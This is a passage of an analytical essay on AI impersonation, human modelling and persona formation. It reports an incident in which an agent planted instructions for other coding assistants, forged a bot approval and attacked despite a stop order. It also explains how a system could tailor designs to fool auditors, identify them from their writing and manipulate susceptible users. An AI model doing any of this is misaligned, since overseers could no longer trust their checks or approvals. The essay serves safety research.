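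Likeness laws have a similar gap. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness, and explicitly includes simulated voices, but it doesn't list a person's way of writing. The federal Take It Down Act, which has required platforms to remove reported material since May 2026, covers only intimate images. Such laws mainly let real people bring a claim after they have been harmed. Nobody can bring one on behalf of an invented person like Lena Brandt, though laws against fraud and hacking don't require the false name to belong to a real person.

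Model refusals can prevent misuse, but only where the developer controls the model, so they do little to stop someone who fine-tunes a small open model on stolen messages. Even a hosted model may have no reason to refuse, because a prompt for a fraud can be the same as one for a harmless imitation. The instructions behind the elephant chat, for example, only asked for messages in one man's style. Refusing to imitate people without their consent would be more useful, but this would require information about who was asking and whether the target had agreed.

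When an agent acts on its own, any refusal has to come partway through a task that nobody intended to be harmful. The Record reports that during the AISI incident, the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning seemed at one point to decline to continue, writing that it wouldn't assist with plans involving social engineering. The summariser then resumed, and the agent, which had not itself refused, carried on. A monitor able to pause the agent might have ended the attack there, although Järviniemi and colleagues warn that an agent can also mislead a monitor by mistakenly claiming that its targets are simulated.

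### Ordinary security, and who gave the instruction

There is a good case that all of this is ordinary security work. AISI recommends standard cyber hygiene as the most effective response, and is tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. Forged letters and false witnesses are much older than computers, so the harm doesn't meet the first condition for a new problem. The AISI incident fails that condition even more clearly, since the agent didn't simulate a particular person.

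Impersonation matters for alignment because people also control AI systems through messages. An operator tells an agent what to do, a reviewer approves a risky step, and a manager tells it to stop. A stranger can redirect an agent that can't tell who sent a message, and an agent can forge the approvals it needs if the reviewer can't tell either. Fraud may cost a company money, but a forged approval could remove the check meant to catch other failures.

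The AISI incident included small versions of both. The agent hid instructions where it expected other people's coding assistants to read and follow them. It also left a fake bot message for the next AI agent, claiming that the malicious change had already been approved. Agents in separate runs found one another's messages and shared accounts, so an account name no longer identified even a single agent.

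A good simulation of a manager would make forged approvals harder to notice. An agent that had read years of her messages could write "fine, go ahead" as she would, and if it handled her mail, it could send this from her real account. The usual defense is to require approval for important actions on a separate device that the agent can't operate, as companies already do for large payments. The risk of forged approvals is therefore a strong reason to do this security work early and to include AI agents among the possible impostors, but it doesn't show that this is a new kind of work.

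Identity checks also can't make an agent obey a genuine instruction. Mythos 5 attacked in three samples despite the added section. Better proof of who wrote "DO NOT ATTACK" might have helped if the model doubted where the order came from. But if it gave more weight to finishing the task, such proof wouldn't have stopped it, and AISI would have needed better alignment training or a network that blocked the attack.

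## How detailed models of people weaken human checks

If an AI system has learned what a manager notices and what she overlooks, it may win her genuine approval for a plan that she would reject if she understood it. The system doesn't need to forge a message or steal an account to do this. A digital signature wouldn't reveal the problem, because it can prove that the approval came from her but not that she was right to give it.

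Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant describe the general worry in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They distinguish people's actual preferences (what they would want on reflection) from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as reading a proposal and approving or rejecting it. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge or approve. It captures these procedures, so a system guided by it can win people's approval without satisfying their actual preferences.

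### What an approval is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a generally intelligent system that designs a city's transit network. The engineers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about invented cities, some of them very strange. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system has no model of the people who will judge the designs, this is fairly good evidence that the designs are good. If it has such a model, the designs may look good partly because the system tailored them to the judges, and the engineers can't tell how much, since their only measure of quality is their own judgement.

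This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. A test score reflects the knowledge of a student who learned the subject, but a student who learned only from past tests can get the same score on a new test while knowing much less. In Kumar and Garrabrant's comparison, the human model corresponds to the past tests and the audit to the new test.

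A simple formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose an auditor's rating $r$ of a design is the design's quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve around zero. The expected quality of a design with rating $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error across the designs the system might propose. If the two are equal, half of a high rating reflects quality. A system that has learned which mistakes the auditor makes can propose designs with much larger upward errors in their ratings. If $\sigma_e$ is three times $\sigma_q$, only a tenth of a high rating reflects quality.

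The same thing happens when the auditor only approves or rejects. Suppose that 10% of designs are good and that 90% of the good ones look good to her. If 5% of bad designs also look good, the chance that an approved design is good is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.67$$

Now suppose the system knows her well enough that 50% of its bad designs look good. The chance falls to 0.17, although she is exactly as careful as before:

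| Bad designs that look good | Chance that an approved design is good | Chance that a rejected design is good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, her approval is uninformative because it leaves the chance at its initial 10%. In the middle row, her rejections are nearly as reliable as in the top row, so a partly compromised audit is still useful for rejecting designs.

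Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove the problem. When engineers reject a design, they usually change the system and try again, which also favours systems whose bad designs look good. Suppose half the versions they might build have the 5% rate and half the 50% rate. If they keep the first version whose design passes, they will keep one with the 50% rate four times out of five, and the chance that the approved design is good is 0.27. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it the weaker pressure because it acts only once per audit. A system with a human model can test thousands of candidate designs against that model before anyone sees one.

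### When the system models this auditor

Kumar and Garrabrant write about models of people in general. Such a model can capture mistakes that most people make, such as trusting a confident summary of a long appendix. A simulation of one auditor could also capture her own mistakes, such as checking every budget but skipping the maintenance schedule.

A second auditor helps much more against deception tailored to the first auditor than against deception that works on both. Suppose the system's bad designs fool the first auditor half the time, and a second auditor, whom the system hasn't studied, passes 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones regardless of the first auditor's verdict. Adding the second auditor raises the chance that an approved design is good from 0.17 to 0.78. But if the system exploits a weakness that both auditors share, so that every bad design that fools one also fools the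 other, adding the second auditor lowers the chance slightly, to 0.15, because the second still rejects some good designs.

Results from existing digital twins suggest that most of their accuracy currently comes from the general model rather than from data about the person, except when new questions closely resemble ones the person has already answered. An auditor who has spent a year approving and rejecting one system's designs has already answered many similar questions. Those decisions are probably more useful for predicting her next verdict than ten years of her private messages.

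Lawyers have always studied their judges, so by the first condition for a new problem, using someone's habits to persuade them is an old harm. But a lawyer can't rehearse a closing speech ten thousand times against a copy of the judge, and the usual precaution of bringing in an unfamiliar judge works only if nobody knows in advance who that judge will be.

### Recognising the auditor from her writing

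An organisation could hide the auditor's name from the system, but this precaution is weaker than it used to be. The large experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 showed that a model can name many prolific writers from one text, and informal tests from April 2026 suggest that the text can be short.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a passage of a fantasy novel. She got the same answer for the column on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's API, so the model probably wasn't reading her account details. Its explanations for its guesses were often nonsense.

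One reader of Piper's article suspected that the model tended to guess Piper because she is known for playing this guessing game. But Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor people to have written anything on the internet, and the model reliably identified him too, which makes the reader's explanation less likely. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers, one of its writers, got the same result with part of his 2019 book, though the book may have been in the model's training data.

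The model couldn't name Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. Given text that one of these friends had written in a group chat, it guessed two other members of the chat. A model may therefore recognise an auditor's social circle without recognising the auditor. It may also infer what the auditor is like. The essay *Truesight* gives the example of a model inferring from one paragraph that the writer is probably a Northern European who works in finance and is typing on a phone.

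Inside a company, the system might only need to pick the auditor from a short list. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested older open models on a similar task. Each model read the title and abstract of a scientific paper and chose its author from five candidates. The best model was right 42% of the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Twenty researchers given the same task were right only 11% of the time, so guessing is the better baseline.

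Even that success depended on who the other candidates were. Gloire and Mitra also had the model name enough candidates to account for half its confidence. When the other candidates worked on unrelated topics, the model named 1.82 people on average and included the author 84% of the time. When they came from a database that matched their research more closely, it named 2.78 people on average and included the author 51.5% of the time, compared with 56% for random sets of the same average size drawn from five people. Topic alone is therefore unlikely to distinguish auditors who all review the same system, so a model would have to rely on their style or on facts they accidentally reveal.

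The facts people mention online can be enough for an agent with web access to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their professional profiles. They removed direct identifiers and gave an agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly identified 226 users and wrongly identified 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who hide. Still, if an auditor mentions her old employer and a conference talk in her comments, an agent can use those details to search for her.

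### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Knowledge about people can also make a system's failures worse. Kumar and Garrabrant consider developers who have a sound design but implement it slightly wrong. Ideally, every system close to the intended design would also be safe, since the developers may build one of those instead. Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, which is fairly harmless. But a system meant to give people what they want would work to give them what they don't want, and the better its model of people, the more harm it could do.

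Manipulation is a less contrived risk. A system trying to hide something or get past a security rule benefits from predicting which mistakes people will make and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

Persuasion experiments partly test how much knowledge of a person helps, and the results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that messages tailored to people's personality or values can beat generic ones, and that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic facts about the other person. But other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. Changing an agent's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but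 didn't consistently affect how much they gave to charity, so an auditor who likes an agent more won't necessarily approve more of its plans.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals that were generic, personalised, or personalised for the wrong kind of person. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies, and wrongly personalised appeals did worst in both. Language models outperformed human writers across the levels of personalisation, so most of their advantage can't have come from knowing the recipient.

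This is roughly what one would expect if most of the tailoring relied on crude guesses about people. A good guess makes a message a little more relevant, but readers can tell from a bad one that the message was meant for somebody else. The studies are weaker evidence about a system that works with the same person for months. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation, and most of the studies it reviewed used one-off situations, such as rating a single message.

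A model can learn to manipulate selectively without a detailed record of anyone, if training teaches it to recognise who is easily influenced. Suppose developers reward a model whenever users approve of its answers. In this invented example, 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation. Honest answers win approval from 80% of both groups, while manipulative answers win it from 95% of susceptible users and 40% of the rest. Overall approval is then 80.0% if the model is always honest, 41.1% if it manipulates everyone, and 80.3% if it manipulates only the susceptible users. Selective manipulation gains only 0.3 points overall, but it gains 15 points in conversations with susceptible users, so training on those conversations would push the model towards manipulation.

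Such a model would pass an ordinary audit. An auditor who isn't susceptible could question it for days and get only honest answers. If she read 100 randomly chosen conversations instead, about two would involve susceptible users, and she would still have to recognise what was happening in them.

The other risks Kumar and Garrabrant describe are more speculative. If a system accurately represents someone's values and acts on them, outsiders can influence it by threatening what that person values. For example, a digital twin that negotiates for a man and has learned that he would pay anything to protect his sister is a better target for blackmail than a program that only compares prices. A system that has to predict people who plan might also develop a planning component with its own aims, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only slightly. They add that a simulated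 person might be able to suffer, a question that matters more for simulated researchers.

### The human simulator

When appearances may be deceptive, people can ask the system what is really going on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a model to answer such questions truthfully may fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building in which an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and proposed actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions that this model predicts people will approve. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent such a trick in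 some way to predict what the camera would show.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that draws on the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes where people are confident of the answer. At least two reporters would do well on those scenes. One, the direct translator, finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. (The name has nothing to do with janus's simulator.)

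The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people would be fooled, which is when the developers wanted a reporter. If the training answers are all correct, both reporters score perfectly and the developers can't tell from the score which one they have. If people make predictable mistakes in 2% of the answers, training favours the wrong reporter, because the direct translator loses points on that 2% while the human simulator copies the mistakes and loses none.

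Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to trick the other observers, and then label the scene using what she knows. She might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software that the observers hadn't thought of. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating an observer who checks for all hundred, and it would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training the assistants to discover and explain what the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor.

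Changing the scoring has similar difficulties. The human simulator responds only to what people can see, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary as required but be no more truthful.

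In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into theorems. They write "evaluation simulator" instead of "human simulator" because the evaluator might be a machine. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on agents' behaviour may still produce one.

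The word "may" matters because the second theorem gives no probability. A training method could still produce honest models nearly every time, though not with certainty. Real models also fall short of the highest possible reward, so training could produce an honest one despite some labelling mistakes. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback using methods that examine a model's internals, so that it doesn't rely on behaviour alone. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes that developers tell the model during training how good each evaluator is, then ask it in use to answer for an ideal one. This depends on the model extrapolating from the evaluators it has seen to one that nobody could supply.

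A reporter that acts as a human simulator imitates whoever labelled its training data. If thousands of people did the labelling, it will mostly learn the mistakes that many of them share, but if one person did, it will learn her mistakes and contain a simulation of her that nobody set out to build. It would then keep confirming what she already believed, including where she was wrong.

An evaluator who checks very little can be easy to model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes how to build simulated users of AI assistants. In one step, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a real conversation and writes down what the user was thinking before their last message. The prompt limits these thoughts to what a normal person could check at a glance, such as format, length and whether the reply covers every part of the request, and rules out deep fact-checking. This probably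 reflects how people use assistants. But if developers trained an assistant to please such simulated users, it would get full marks for replies with errors that nobody notices at a glance.

### Whether to build systems without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more practical work on systems without human models, an area they considered neglected, though they didn't claim their arguments were decisive. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with them in replies to their post and in a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in 2021.

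Part of Shah's case is that ruling out human models would mean giving up one of the better ways to supervise a system, which is to give feedback on its reasoning as well as its results. An overseer who looks only at results can miss dangerous reasoning that led to a good result, but feedback on the reasoning teaches the system how people think. Shah accepted during the conversation that such feedback adds a lot of human information to a system that does physics. He illustrated this with made-up figures, a tenfold increase for the physics system and about 1% for a system that does marketing, which has to model people anyway. He still expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation.

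By then, Garrabrant had changed his main argument. He worried more about whether an overseer could tell modelling people from manipulating them by looking inside a system than about whether the system would drift from the first to the second. An overseer can distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people relatively easily, but may find it too hard to distinguish helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If an overseer can enforce a ban on all reasoning about people but not a ban on manipulation, the first ban is safer. He also admitted that a system that learned to reason without human guidance might reason in ways that people find hard to follow, and that he couldn't easily compare this risk with the risk of manipulation.

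Shah agreed that a physics system somewhat smarter than people would probably be safer without a human model. He was more afraid of building far more capable systems that way. If such a system had goals and sought resources, it would have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and could do so quickly.

Another objection is that avoiding human models makes a system less useful. Shah measures information about what people want in bits, each of which halves the range of things a system might do, so twenty bits pick out one behaviour from about a million. A general rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" supplies only a few bits, and a system that has many bits understands people well, which makes it a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. Their own example of a transit system is for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces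 of its designer.

Some valuable work can be done with very little information about people. In the conversation, Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He and Garrabrant disagreed about whether enough could be done this way to matter. Garrabrant thought it was likely enough to deserve serious attention, because no other plan satisfied him. Shah thought that plans using human feedback were more than a hundred times as likely to work.

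The way AI has developed has since decided much of this choice. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training systems in computer-generated worlds, which seemed much less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. Today's leading systems are language models trained on human text, so they have models of people in general before anyone gives them a task, and an organisation that uses them can't remove those models.

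A developer can still limit what a system learns about particular auditors. A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit, so twenty verdicts reveal at most twenty bits about the auditor who gave them, while a page of written comments may reveal her style, priorities and name. Bare verdicts don't provide the detailed feedback on reasoning that Shah wants, but some reviewers can comment at length during training while others do the final audit. The developer can choose the final auditors at random after the system has finished its work, and keep their past decisions and messages out of its reach.

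Each audit that leads to a change in the system slightly reduces this independence, so the final auditors also need replacing from time to time. Replacing them doesn't help with mistakes that nearly everybody makes, so the organisation also needs tests that don't rely on anyone's impression, such as running the code in isolation or simulating the timetable with a million passengers.

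## Whether a simulated person brings that person's motives

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on ten years of emails from its best negotiator. The company wants her skill, but the emails also record her loyalties, her grudges and perhaps a habit of hiding bad news until the contract is signed. The model may learn all of these, along with motives she never had.

### How an assistant gets its character

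Most of the evidence on how models acquire a character comes from ordinary AI assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to write many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If an example pairs a request $x$ with a reply $y$, training gives more weight to every persona $a$ that would have replied that way:

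$$P(a \mid x, y) \propto P(a)\,P(y \mid x, a)$$

This leaves a range of personas, and the conversation narrows it further. Some users get around a model's refusals by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. *The persona selection model* interprets these examples as overwhelming evidence that the assistant in this conversation obeys every request.

Assistants sometimes behave as if their character were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Stories about AI also influence how assistants behave. When someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock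 example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that any of Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and others on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. If $h$ is the internal state at some point and $v$ is the direction for a trait, a researcher can strengthen the trait by replacing $h$ with

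$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where $c$ is a positive number, or weaken it with a negative one. Prompts and training data both move a model along these directions, which suggests that training partly does what a prompt does. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds that emotional content is as easy to read from the internal states of base models as from those of finished assistants. Later training apparently reorganises this information but doesn't create it.

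Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI system does, or that it is one consistent character. They accept that later training can teach new abilities. They also warn that researchers may find features reused from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, in which case the published evidence makes their account look better supported than it is.

### Bad code and bad character

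Emergent misalignment is the best-known result that the persona selection model tries to explain. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered, without comment, with code that contained a security hole. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time.

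The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The code was the same, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind it. A persona that secretly puts security flaws in a customer's program is probably malicious, while one that does so on request is probably just helpful.

A critic in the discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed pleasant. One of the authors replied that the examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the few lines the model had to fill in always contained a security hole. That consistency matters because, if a careless programmer leaves a hole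 in 30% of such tasks and a saboteur in all of them (both figures are invented), ten holes in a row favour the saboteur by about 170,000 to 1.

The critic is still right that predictions made in advance would be better evidence. The calculation also implies that after 6,000 examples the model should be practically certain it is playing a saboteur, yet GPT-4o answered four out of five questions acceptably. Either the character it settled on misbehaves only occasionally, or training resembles weighing evidence less than the theory suggests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied across questions. They could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question from its internal response to that question before the narrow training. This fits the idea that bad training draws out tendencies the model already has.

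Persona vectors may offer a way to repair a misaligned model, but so far they have only partly worked. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing its internal state towards honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

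### A few facts can bring a whole person

Harmless training data can also have such effects. In late 2025, Betley and others trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, they trained a model on biographical facts that fit Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless on its own, but the model adopted his persona well beyond the subjects the facts covered.

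The odds show why a few facts can be enough. Let $T$ be the hypothesis that a particular person is speaking. If the facts $f_1$ to $f_n$ are independent of one another, they change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(T \mid f_1 \ldots f_n)}{P(\text{not } T \mid f_1 \ldots f_n)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(f_i \mid T)}{P(f_i \mid \text{not } T)}$$

Suppose the odds that the target is speaking start at one to a million, and each fact is true of the target and of one in five other people. The probability that it is the target is 0.3% after five facts, 28% after eight and 91% after ten. Each fact only multiplies the odds by five, so a filter that checks training examples one at a time would find nothing to remove. Once the model has inferred who is speaking, it can also draw on everything else it has learned about that person, including aims that none of the examples mentioned.

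This works for Hitler because models' training data contains so much about him. Similar facts about the negotiator would only get a model to simulate a type of person, such as a successful saleswoman in her fifties.

### How deep the role goes

A model can play someone convincingly without adopting that person's view of the world. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play ten historical figures and five typical members of past eras. They chose false statements that each person would have believed. One for Darwin was that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to measure whether the model represented each statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

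They also had the model assert each statement, then challenged it by asking whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the statement. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
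| Narrow harmful data (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on 300 answers took on the right identity in 98.4% of tests, but they usually abandoned the person's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. Prompts also changed the models' internal representations very little, even when they listed up to 32 facts about the person's life without a name. Open Character Training goes further by training the model on a written description of the character's outlook, then on the character's reflections about itself. The results in the bottom row are for different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

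Sturgeon and colleagues tested beliefs about facts, not motives, and they acknowledge that their probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Still, the results suggest that a light imitation of the negotiator would leave most of the underlying model unchanged. But an imitation with access to the company's mail could harm a customer by sending a vindictive message, whether or not anything inside the model resembles the negotiator's grudge.

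### Her motives, a stereotype, or the model's own

If the simulated negotiator hides a product fault from a customer, the real negotiator may have done the same, and the model could have learned it from her emails. Or she may never have done it, and the model may be reproducing a stereotype of negotiators. Turchin's simulation was more vulgar than he is, apparently because of stereotypes about men like him. A third possibility is that the underlying model has an aim of its own that the sale happens to serve.

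Comparisons can help tell these causes apart. If she also conceals faults when given the same cases, the motive is probably hers. If she doesn't, but simulations of other negotiators do, a stereotype is the more likely cause. If the model also conceals faults when it plays a nurse or works as an ordinary assistant, and always to the same end, the most likely cause is the underlying model. The company could remove the offending emails in the first case and collect more evidence about her in the second, but neither would help if the aim came from the underlying model. These comparisons need her cooperation, and she may behave better in a test than at work.

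A simulated person's real motives may also show only when someone provokes her. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. After this training, the ordinary Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. It never gave harmful advice to polite users, so polite testers would have missed the problem.

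Those 100 stories were 1.7% of the data. The largest archives in the three-minute chats held about 13,000 messages, and 1.7% of that is about 220. Many people have probably sent that many messages in anger. But angry messages may teach a model less than stories written to show one pattern, and nobody seems to have run the experiment with a real person's archive.

Traits in the stories affected the Assistant even though every character was human and the model only had to write the stories. Traits that never appeared in speech also had an effect. When the narration hinted through body language that a helpful character disliked spreadsheets, the Assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The Assistant also adopted more from characters who resembled it, so a polite, helpful colleague with one bad habit might pass that habit on more easily than a rude colleague would.

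*Story Imprinting* suggests that this result may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contain no evidence about the Assistant itself. A defender of the theory could reply that the stories are evidence about what helpful people are like, and so indirectly about the Assistant. That reply is reasonable, but the theory would again be explaining a result only after it was found.

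Stereotypes are harder to trace because they have no single source. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant's values as possibly a mix from many speakers, which nobody chose as a set. A simulated private person's values are probably also a mix, with a few from the target and the rest from people who write like her.

Some of the pieces may come from other models, because builders often train one model on examples written by another. In the role-playing study, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 300 answers for each historical figure. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that this practice can pass on misalignment. A misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and training on them could make another model misaligned even after the experimenters removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

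### When the character hides something else

The worry about the underlying model is clearest in *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs*, which distinguishes misaligned characters from misaligned simulators. Its example of a misaligned character begins with a prompt that introduces a solution to a hard scientific problem by "Joe", who has answered every question in his field correctly. The model infers that the most likely explanation for this record is that Joe is a demon, Azazel, who wants paperclips and is trying to earn people's trust. The "solution" it writes is a plan for a paperclip factory. The simulator has done its job by predicting what the supposed author would write, but the author it inferred is misaligned.

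In the case of a misaligned simulator, the program that training has found is itself an agent, Azazel, who wants paperclips and is separate from any character in the text. He predicts text accurately because training would otherwise replace him, and he plays Joe, Darth Vader and the helpful assistant equally well. Once people rely on the system for important decisions, he stops predicting and pursues paperclips. Choosing a kinder character wouldn't help, because Azazel would be playing that one too.

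Commenters found this implausible for language models. A demon who predicts text for a hidden reason seems more complicated than a program that just predicts text, so training should find the simpler program first. One commenter also thought the idea fits systems trained to act in the world better than pure text predictors. But the most capable models now get a lot of training in carrying out tasks, so that objection is less reassuring for them.

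In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of one agent behind the characters a model plays. They trained a probe to predict which of two tasks the model would choose as the ordinary Assistant, then applied it while the model played other characters. An evil character's preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146), but the probe's predictions for that character correlated positively with its actual preferences (0.243). This suggests that the characters share some of the mechanism for ranking options, even though they rank them differently.

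If a single agent were playing all the characters, we might expect some preference to persist across them. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such a preference, which is some evidence against a hidden agent in the two open models they studied. It is much weaker evidence against an aim that shows only in rare circumstances, since Azazel would choose the same tasks as the current character.

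Marks and colleagues report slight evidence to the contrary. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task the model likes, and tails meant a harmful one it dislikes. The model continued the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before its later training usually treated the two outcomes as about equally likely.

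The preference therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. That could mean that the underlying model has preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over into other characters. If they do, the simulated negotiator may sometimes choose what an AI assistant would prefer, even when her emails suggest she would choose differently.

### Imitating a good person

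If training on harmless facts about a villain can give a model the villain's character, training on facts about a good person might give it a good one. A developer could train an assistant to answer as Abraham Lincoln would, instead of writing a list of rules for it. A real person's values have at least fitted together in one life, while an invented character may have gaps that a model fills unpredictably. Marks and colleagues cite some evidence that good examples help. In work by Tice and others, more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining data led to a better-behaved assistant.

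But good people have motives that would be awkward in an AI system. Lincoln presumably wanted to stay alive and would have objected if someone proposed to edit his opinions. Marks and colleagues list traits they think an AI may need but few human characters have, such as comfort with being switched off or modified, and the ability to work with many copies of itself. They also warn that a model may portray the Assistant as resentful if it represents the Assistant as someone forced to work. Faithfully imitating a person with a strong sense of justice could make that resentful portrayal more likely.

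A simulated person's self-doubt may carry over to the model too. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained in the role of an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Models trained to believe that they were incapable later answered "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more often on tasks unrelated to counselling, and were more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong. All the models still refused at least 94% of harmful requests, so a standard safety test wouldn't have revealed the change. Simulating a decent but insecure person could produce a system that is harmless but gives up too early.

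Even a well-chosen character may not last. *The Assistant Axis* describes "persona drift", in which a model slips from its usual character into harmful or bizarre behaviour, and Marks and colleagues mention emotional conversations as one trigger. Even if only one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a system that holds 100 conversations a day has about a 97% chance of at least one such failure within a year. A person with the same rate of lapses might go decades without one because they make fewer decisions.

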